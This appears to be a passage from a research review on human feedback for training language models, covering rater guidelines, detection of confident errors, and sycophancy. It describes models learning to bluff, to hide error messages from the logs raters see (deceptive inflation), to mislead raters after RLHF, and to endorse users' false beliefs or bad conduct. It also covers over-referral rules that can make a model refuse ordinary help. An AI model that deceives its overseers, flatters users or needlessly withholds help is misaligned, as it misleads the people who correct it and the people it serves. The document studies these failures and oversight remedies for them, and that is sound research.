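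A model that learned each specific rule separately was also better at detecting violations than one that learned only a general category of unsafe conversations. The rule-based model had an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the general model had 0.77. With half the data, the rule-based model scored 0.81 and the general one 0.69.

Listing all the rules in the instructions was less effective than assigning raters a specific rule. Raters who were asked to provoke any kind of harm, with all the specific rules listed as examples, seldom tried to get financial advice out of the model, while raters assigned that rule tried far more often. The same could easily happen in ordinary labelling, where a rater with a long guideline open in another window may judge by the two or three points that come to mind.

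HelpSteer3's high agreement score does not show that its detailed guidelines solved the problem of disagreement, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing outliers. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and larger differences lower the score more. Each pair of answers received three to five ratings, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2.

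Suppose five annotators score a pair of answers 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The filter keeps the first three scores, which average 1.67, and the dataset records that the second answer is better. Two of the five annotators thought the opposite, one of them strongly, but the final label omits their disagreement. They may have been careless, or they may have noticed the third dividend cut that the others missed.

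Annotators may also keep some habits that a guideline discourages. HelpSteer3 annotators were supposed to consider length only when everything else was equal, yet 31% of their written explanations contained words related to it. Many of those words, such as "detailed" and "comprehensive", could refer to completeness, which annotators were supposed to consider, so the share of violations is unknown. Ratings may also depend on the company that managed the annotators. Annotators hired through Scale AI tended to express clear preferences, while those hired through the translation company Translated, who handled languages other than English, gave more cautious ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, though the prompts also differed.

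Raters' confidence in their instructions is weak evidence that the instructions are clear. All 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but pairs of contractors who labelled the training data still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Some of those disagreements were probably over responses of similar quality.

### Agreement can reward the wrong guideline

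High agreement among raters shows that they are applying the same standard, but that standard may be a bad one. Raters told to pick whichever answer contained more exclamation marks would agree almost perfectly. Replacing "Is this good advice?" with "Does this mention a risk?" could likewise raise agreement while making the labels less useful.

DeepMind's questions to Sparrow's raters about evidence involve a similar trade-off. Raters said whether each factual reply was plausible and whether the web page quoted beside it supported the claim. They answered yes to both for 78% of the best model's replies with evidence. These questions are easier than "Is this true?" because the rater can answer them by reading a short passage. But a reply can be faithful to a web page that is wrong, as Glaese and colleagues acknowledge. Easier questions therefore need a separate check for accuracy, which the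 researchers did on 100 of Sparrow's conversations.

Selecting raters for agreement can also exclude the most valuable work. When Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's choices, those who discussed difficult topics with the model often received lower agreement scores, because the better answer was harder to identify. A lab that dismissed them would have ended up with more consistent data, but the data would have covered easier conversations.

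A more informative test would compare the labels a guideline produces with the judgements of informed requesters. Suppose raters using guideline A agree with each other 90% of the time and with informed requesters 60% of the time, while the figures for guideline B are 75% and 70%. A lab that looks only at agreement among raters will choose A, even though B gives it better labels. Thomas and colleagues used much the same test to choose GPT-4's labelling instructions at Bing. A lab could test several human guidelines on a few hundred prompts whose writers had seen the relevant facts before judging the answers.

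### Whose values are in the rules?

Some rules that seem to define quality are choices about how people should live or how a company should protect itself. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow wasn't allowed to build a relationship with the user or claim to have opinions, and it had to suggest seeing a doctor instead of giving medical advice. DeepMind based the first two rules on research about people who rely too much on humanlike machines, and consulted an in-house legal expert on the wording of the rules about professional advice. The medical rule makes sense for a 2022 chatbot that often made mistakes, but it gives little help to someone who can't afford a doctor, or who has just seen one and wants to understand the diagnosis. A lonely user who has thought carefully about the risks might also want some companionship from a chatbot.

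These rules apply the paternalism discussed earlier to thousands of labels at once. When raters follow their own standards, one may favour responses that refer every patient to a doctor and another may favour direct answers, so their biases partly cancel out. If a guideline requires all of them to prefer the referral, the reward model learns a strong, consistent preference for referrals. Under strong optimisation pressure, the trained model may then refer people to a doctor even for minor injuries such as paper cuts.

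The best reply is that training without a written guideline still builds in someone's values. When the few workers who supplied most of Anthropic's early data decided for themselves what counted as helpful, their habits became the standard, and nobody outside the project could read it or object to it. By contrast, anyone can read Sparrow's rule about doctors and argue that it should make an exception for people who have already seen one. Written instructions can also be corrected. OpenAI revised its InstructGPT instructions during the project whenever they proved confusing or inconsistent.

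This reply justifies writing the standard down, but not every rule in it. Guideline writers can reduce the risk by tying rules to the user's aims where they can. "Prefer the answer that refers the user to a doctor" could become "Prefer a referral when the user needs an examination or treatment that a chatbot can't provide". The second rule takes more thought to apply, and raters will probably agree on it less often, but it gives them a reason they could explain to the user.

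Guidelines also need a general rule, since no list of specific rules covers everything. When raters tried to make the model behind Sparrow cause harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered. That is only about 3%, but without the general rule, raters would not have been told to look for these harms.

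## Helping raters catch convincing wrong answers

A guideline that puts truth first works only if raters notice when an answer is false. Suppose the retired teacher asks how reliable the utility company's dividend has been. One answer wrongly states that the company has paid a steady dividend for ten years. The other admits to not knowing and suggests checking the annual reports. A rater who misses the error will probably find the first answer more useful.

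Say the confident answer wins 80% of the time when the rater misses the error and 10% when the rater catches it. If raters catch a share c of such errors, the confident answer wins with probability

$$P = 0.8(1-c) + 0.1c = 0.8 - 0.7c$$

Bluffing wins less than half of comparisons only when c, the share of errors raters catch, exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If raters catch 40% of errors, bluffing wins 52% of comparisons and earns a reward 0.08 higher than honesty. Even with this small edge, a policy that started out giving the two answers equally often would bluff 69% of the time under strong optimisation pressure (β = 0.1).

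Bluffing is harder to discourage when some guesses are right. If half of the confident answers are correct, and the correct ones also win 80% of the time, the average win rate is 0.8 − 0.35c. Raters would have to catch 86% of the errors for guessing to lose more often than it wins. A lab could also make undetected bluffs win less often by writing guidelines that persuade raters to value an honest "I'm not sure" more. If undetected bluffs won only 60% of the time, the original threshold would fall from 43% to 20%. The risk is that the model would start answering "I'm not sure" to questions it could answer correctly.

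### Confident answers and hurried readers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much a confident tone hides. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then asked paid raters to mark errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers carefully themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

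| Style of answer | Raters | Researchers | Most that raters can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the raters' figure divided by the researchers', which assumes that every error the raters marked was real. Only the cautious style exceeds the 43% threshold. The researchers' rates are based on roughly 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The overall gap between raters and researchers is much too large to be explained by a few answers.

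The instructions told raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But raters earned £0.60 per pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to check two answers for seven kinds of error. The results may reflect these working conditions as much as any tendency to favour confident prose.

Overall ratings were even less sensitive to mistakes. Hosking and colleagues modelled the general quality scores given by a separate group of raters and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), although better answers may just sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was also more assertive than the other models at a given level of quality. This is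 only weak evidence that RLHF was responsible, because the models differed in many other ways.

Raters often don't read the whole answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so that 300 raters had to move a mouse over the words to read them. The raters skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the one they rejected. They went back to the answer they chose in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%. Raters are thus more likely to miss a false claim or a useful warning if it comes in the last paragraph.

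Studies that tracked eye movements found similar habits. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track where 59 paid workers looked as they questioned chatbots. The workers focused mostly on the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answers. The researchers had already removed 24 other workers, mainly for poor summaries of their conversations.

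Using more precise laboratory equipment, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found in *OASST-ETC Dataset* that 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, never rested their eyes on about half the words in short answers. Readers normally skip many small words, so the participants didn't necessarily miss half the content. They also spent slightly longer per word on answers that the dataset's original raters had rejected. If clumsy writing slows readers down, raters may check fluent wrong answers less carefully.

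Slower reading is not a reliable sign of better judgement. In the mouse-tracking study, raters who disagreed with each other had read a little more slowly than those who agreed, perhaps because difficult comparisons take longer. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of answers, which would at least encourage raters to read to the end.

### When raters see only part of the work

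Even careful raters can't check what they aren't shown. An AI agent may visit twenty web pages or run a hundred commands, while the rater sees only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from raters in this position.

In their model, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what the agent did, and prefers the work that seems more valuable given that belief. Standard RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything, so it learns how good the work looks. Write J for the true average value of a policy's work and J_obs for its average value as it looks to the rater. Then

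$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Training pushes up the left-hand side. The policy can achieve that by doing better work, but also by raising E⁺ or lowering E⁻. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the policy that does the best work:

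- **Deceptive inflation** means that the rater overestimates the policy's work more, and the policy looks better overall.
- **Overjustification** means that the rater underestimates the policy's work less, but the work itself is worse.

Assuming that the same events always produce the same evidence, they prove that at least one of these must occur if the best-looking policy isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't look the best. This follows from the equation because the best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

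One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. Attempts succeed half the time. A rater who sees an empty log thinks it equally likely that the agent didn't try or that it hid a failure, and so values the log at −3, the average of 0 and −6.

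| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |
| Tries and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The rater could prevent this by assuming, with more than 83% confidence, that an empty log conceals a failure. But such suspicion can backfire when attempts succeed only 10% of the time and the agent should leave the software alone. Trying openly is then worth −3.9 on average, but a rater who is 90% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure values the empty log at −5.4. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail rather than leave the log empty. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan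 the next step.

If engineers knew what raters could see and what they assumed about the rest, they could correct for it. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a corrected version found it in three, once by luck. The correction can't always work, because different goals can produce identical ratings. It also requires knowing what a rater assumes about an empty log, and raters may differ. Showing raters the evidence is simpler where possible, and it helped the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* spot failed tasks.

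### Does RLHF make errors more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers:

- In a reading task called QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes.
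- In a programming task called APPS, the model wrote a short program. The 10 raters, students with experience in the programming language Python, had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in an earlier trial had mostly relied on a few simple tests. In the table, a false positive is a wrong answer that a rater accepts as right.

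| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater errors | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, raters judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance.

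Low effort doesn't explain the decline. Raters earned more for correct judgements, and those on the reading task used their full three minutes with both models. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more relevant and consistent. The trained model's programs were harder to follow and more likely to pass raters' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater tried but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a rater wrote.

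Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for this experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. During training on the reading task, the reward model never saw the story, and the policy saw only about the first 480 tokens. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, about 86% to 88% didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't tell whether its answers were right, so the policy could learn little besides how to sound plausible.

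The critics then repaired the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompting but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the story, although the other changes may have contributed.

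According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters often can't check a long source either. The first author also pointed out that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story. The critics answer that those judges had other information to rely on, and that the paper never mentioned these limits. The critics' argument is stronger, because a reader of the paper would reasonably have assumed that the model could read the story it was answering questions about.

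The critics reran only one of the three training settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't measure whether the errors that remained after the repair had become more convincing. In the human study, experienced, motivated raters with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model than from the untrained one, and this important result therefore still stands. But the experiment no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary, well-built RLHF has this effect, at least for the reading task.

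The programming result has weaknesses too, but they are less serious. About a third of the problems were cut short in training, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The reward was also crude, though a hurried rater who runs two easy tests would judge programs in much the same way.

Both studies suggest that training produces convincing errors when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and mostly improves accuracy when it can. Even without a bug, the reward can't make this distinction when raters label answers they have no means of checking. The problem can then get worse over time. With the task-specific reward, the share of errors that raters caught fell from 59% to 35%. If the same happened with the teacher's question, bluffing would win 39% of comparisons before training and 56% after.

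### More time, experts and search results

Giving raters more time and hiring better-qualified ones are obvious remedies, but the evidence for them is indirect. Wen and colleagues didn't vary either. The researchers in the assertiveness study found eleven times as many errors in assertive answers as paid raters did, which shows that careful checking can find many errors raters miss. But the researchers differed from the raters in expertise, time and motivation, so a lab can't tell which of these to pay for.

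Google DeepMind has better evidence on search. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters could search the web and took a little over two minutes per sentence, but individually they got only 75.1% right. A majority vote among several raters raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that also searched the web got 87.7%.

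The AI was least reliable on 280 sentences where its confidence was low. It got 60.5% of these right, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. When raters also saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This implies that raters with this help got about 85% of the 280 sentences right, although the raters with and without help took part in different rounds.

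The help was less useful when the assistant showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence as well as evidence, because raters relied on it too much and made mistakes when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As raters gained practice, though, even the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help began to reduce it.

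### Critiques

A model can also write a critique of each answer for the rater to read. Jain and colleagues describe the results as mixed for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may defer to it and so add nothing.

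The search experiment suggests that a critique is more useful when it gives the rater something to check. For example, "Answer A says the dividend has been steady for ten years; here is the company's payment record" is more useful than "Answer A is wrong about the dividend", which only invites the rater to agree. Labs should test this format directly, since a critic can also mislead by choosing which records to show.

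### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's errors. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer that may be right or wrong. Ordinary labelling resembles consultancy in that a chatbot usually argues for its own answer and nobody argues back.

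*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The drop with an adviser was largest among people who began with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%. When the adviser argued against their initial view, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

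*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest human experiments, which used ten unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy started below chance partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic, so the result shows that debate can correct mistaken beliefs. Judges still chose the wrong statement more than four times in ten after the debate. A single adviser again did not improve accuracy.

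These results come from different tasks with different starting points, so the last column of this table shows the change in the number of errors.

| Aid | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of raters (Jain and colleagues) | 75.1% | 80.6% | −22% |
| Raters replace the AI on doubtful sentences (Jain and colleagues) | 87.7% | 89.3% | −13% |
| Search evidence for those raters (Jain and colleagues) | 89.3% | 91.3% | −19% |
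| Debate on COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 63.2% | 70.1% | −19% |
| Debate on technology (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| Single adviser on COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 61.4% | 60.0% | +4% |
| Single adviser on technology (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% | 48.8% | +5% |

None of the helpful aids removes even a third of the errors. A majority vote does about as well as debate and is much easier to organise, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters share. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with groups of judges, combining the two methods worked best, with a weighted vote after a debate raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

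A single adviser can mislead by controlling what the judge looks at. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. More capable advisers may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

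Debate has limits too. In earlier studies, it helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone when both had the same information. Using weaker AI models as judges instead of humans would make debate cheap enough for large-scale training, but Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they tried it. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant.

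Researchers have also begun to use debate in training itself. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the engineers wanted) compared with standard AI feedback. They also cite another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in which debate did best at a given gap in ability between overseer and AI. Every method, including debate, became less successful as the AI grew stronger.

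### Measuring how many errors raters catch

A lab can test whether training rewards bluffing by mixing answers with known errors into its raters' normal work and measuring how often they catch the errors. With 200 such answers and a catch rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, just enough to distinguish 50% from the 43% threshold in the dividend example. The lab would also need to measure how often raters prefer a bluff when they miss the error and when they catch it, because the threshold depends on both rates.

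The test should use errors from the current version of the model. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study caught far fewer of the trained model's errors than of the untrained model's, so a test that used only the untrained model's errors would have overstated their reliability. The lab should also repeat the test with and without each aid as raters gain experience, since an aid that improves a new rater's accuracy can reduce it later.

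## Keeping flattery and agreement from being rewarded

Some wrong answers win comparisons because raters miss the error, and others because they please the user, even when the rater knows they are wrong. Researchers call an answer sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. There are at least three kinds of sycophancy.

| Kind | The teacher writes | A sycophantic reply | How to tell that it goes too far |
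|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a false claim | "This company has never cut its dividend, has it?" | "No, it's very dependable." | Check the company's record |
| Praise beyond merit | "Here's my plan: all my savings in one company." | "What a thorough plan!" | Ask a competent adviser |
| Endorsement of the user's conduct | "I put my sister's half of our inheritance into the shares without asking her." | "You were looking after you both." | Hear the sister's side and decide how siblings should treat each other |

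*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes among sycophancy about facts, judgements and feelings. This matters for training because only factual claims can be checked against something like an answer key.

Agreement can be appropriate. If the company had never cut its dividend, "it's very dependable" might be a fair reply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the model validates the user even though the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They call the opposite error, strongly challenging a valid claim, inappropriate pushback.

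### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave a poem or an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

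To look for the cause, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then predicted the workers' choices with

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win. Truthfulness also helped an answer, and no single feature changed its chances by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers' choices thus favoured agreement, but only slightly.

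A second experiment tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false reply, but the false reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

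The researchers deliberately made the comparison difficult for truthful replies to win. For each misconception, they drew 4,096 agreeing replies and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, so the 95% probably reflects detail and polish as well as agreement. Human judges also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judges were not users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up, so many of their mistakes probably came from believing the false replies rather than from politeness.

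Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 candidates made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training also contributed.

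Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated users who were right from users who were wrong, which Sharma's regression did not do. They used an AI grader that matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items, and applied it to Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, votes from Chatbot Arena and the newer Community Alignment dataset, which has annotators in five countries. The gap in the next two tables is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

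| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap comes from cases where agreement is appropriate:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
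| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these figures weaken the simple story that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. That seems right in general, since Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user was wrong about a moral matter. But Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, showed their strongest preference for agreement in that same case. Their gap also grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when much did, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The datasets differ in their prompts, models, annotators and instructions, so it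 is hard to say which difference matters.

### Telling people that they behaved well

Arena's result for moral claims fits a larger experiment on personal advice. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and counted how often each one explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

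| Prompts | Models' endorsement | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 48 points above people's | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 47% | None given |

The paper reports that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means percentage points. On general advice, it gives each model's difference from the human rate of 39%. An average difference of 48 points puts the models at about 87%, whereas a 48% relative increase would put them at 58%. For the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero, so a relative increase is undefined. The 49% figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7.

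These rates leave out replies that took no explicit side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies counted, so the 87% endorsement rate does not apply to all conversations. The rate for Reddit is zero because the researchers picked posts where readers' overall verdict went against the writer, though individual readers may still have disagreed.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict that Reddit readers had judged against them, and read one reply. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half the participants got replies that endorsed their behaviour, and half got replies that didn't. The table shows the effect of endorsement in points on a seven-point scale.

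| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source of those replies more, and were more willing to consult it again. If these ratings had been used as training labels, they would have rewarded the replies that made people less likely to apologise or admit fault.

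A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Training a model to sound more neutral would probably not solve the problem, because the harm comes from what the reply endorses. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not help either. They trusted it less than a reply credited to a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

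The study has two important limits. It compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether flattery left people worse off than no advice. Also, nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor disputes. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot was the one that misled them. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because outsiders had agreed on a verdict, though outsiders can be wrong.

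### How training amplifies a small tilt

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when training turns raters' slight preference for agreement into a stronger habit. Take a prompt that reveals a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let k be the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β in the formulas used so far. The ideal policy described earlier, which weights the starting model's answers by e^(kr), agrees at a rate of

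$$P_{\text{trained}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{kr}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]}$$

where both averages are over the starting model's answers. The starting rate of agreement is E[A]. Subtracting it gives

$$\text{change} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{kr}] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,e^{kr})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{kr}]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when agreement covaries positively with e^(kr), meaning that agreeing answers have a higher average e^(kr) than correcting ones.

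Suppose the starting model agrees with the teacher's false claim about the dividend 30% of the time, agreeing answers all score 0.5 higher than correcting ones, and k = 2 (β = 0.5). Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.72, raising them from 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 to 1.16, or a 54% chance of agreement. The increase is smaller when the starting model reliably gets the fact right. From a starting rate of 1%, the same training would raise agreement only to 2.7%.

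The reward gap of 0.5 comes from the raters. In a mixed pair, raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices correctly, the log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs, equal the average reward gap between the two groups of answers. A gap of 0.5 means that raters choose agreement about 62% of the time. If the model describes their choices only roughly, the average log-odds guarantee a reward gap in the same direction only when they are larger than the model's error.

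Averaging log-odds is different from counting wins. Suppose agreeing answers beat nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time but lose to the tenth, a superb one, 99% of the time. They win 54% of all mixed comparisons, yet the average log-odds are

$$0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$$

so on average the reward model favours correction. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can outweigh many that narrowly lose.

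Rare answers can also have the opposite effect. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the remaining 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers score 0.33 lower on average. With weak optimisation (k = 0.5), agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. At k = 2 it rises to 90%, because the charming answers get a weight of e^6, or about 400. A lab that checked only a lightly trained version would not detect this rise.

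To measure how often reward models favor agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to each of a set of factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

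The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and fewer on the other prompts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, especially because they had measured the tilt on answers from a different model. The test doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter the problem, since the researchers attached a false belief to every prompt and instructed the model to write both kinds of answer.

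### Can comparisons avoid the problem?

Some critics think that comparisons inevitably produce sycophancy. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that "better" combines accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities, and that how much each matters depends on the user and on the other qualities. A choice between two answers reduces all of this to a single bit. Agreement tends to go with perceived quality and is easy for a model to detect, so the model learns it and misses subtler qualities. On this view, more comparisons would not help, because the problem is the kind of signal they provide.

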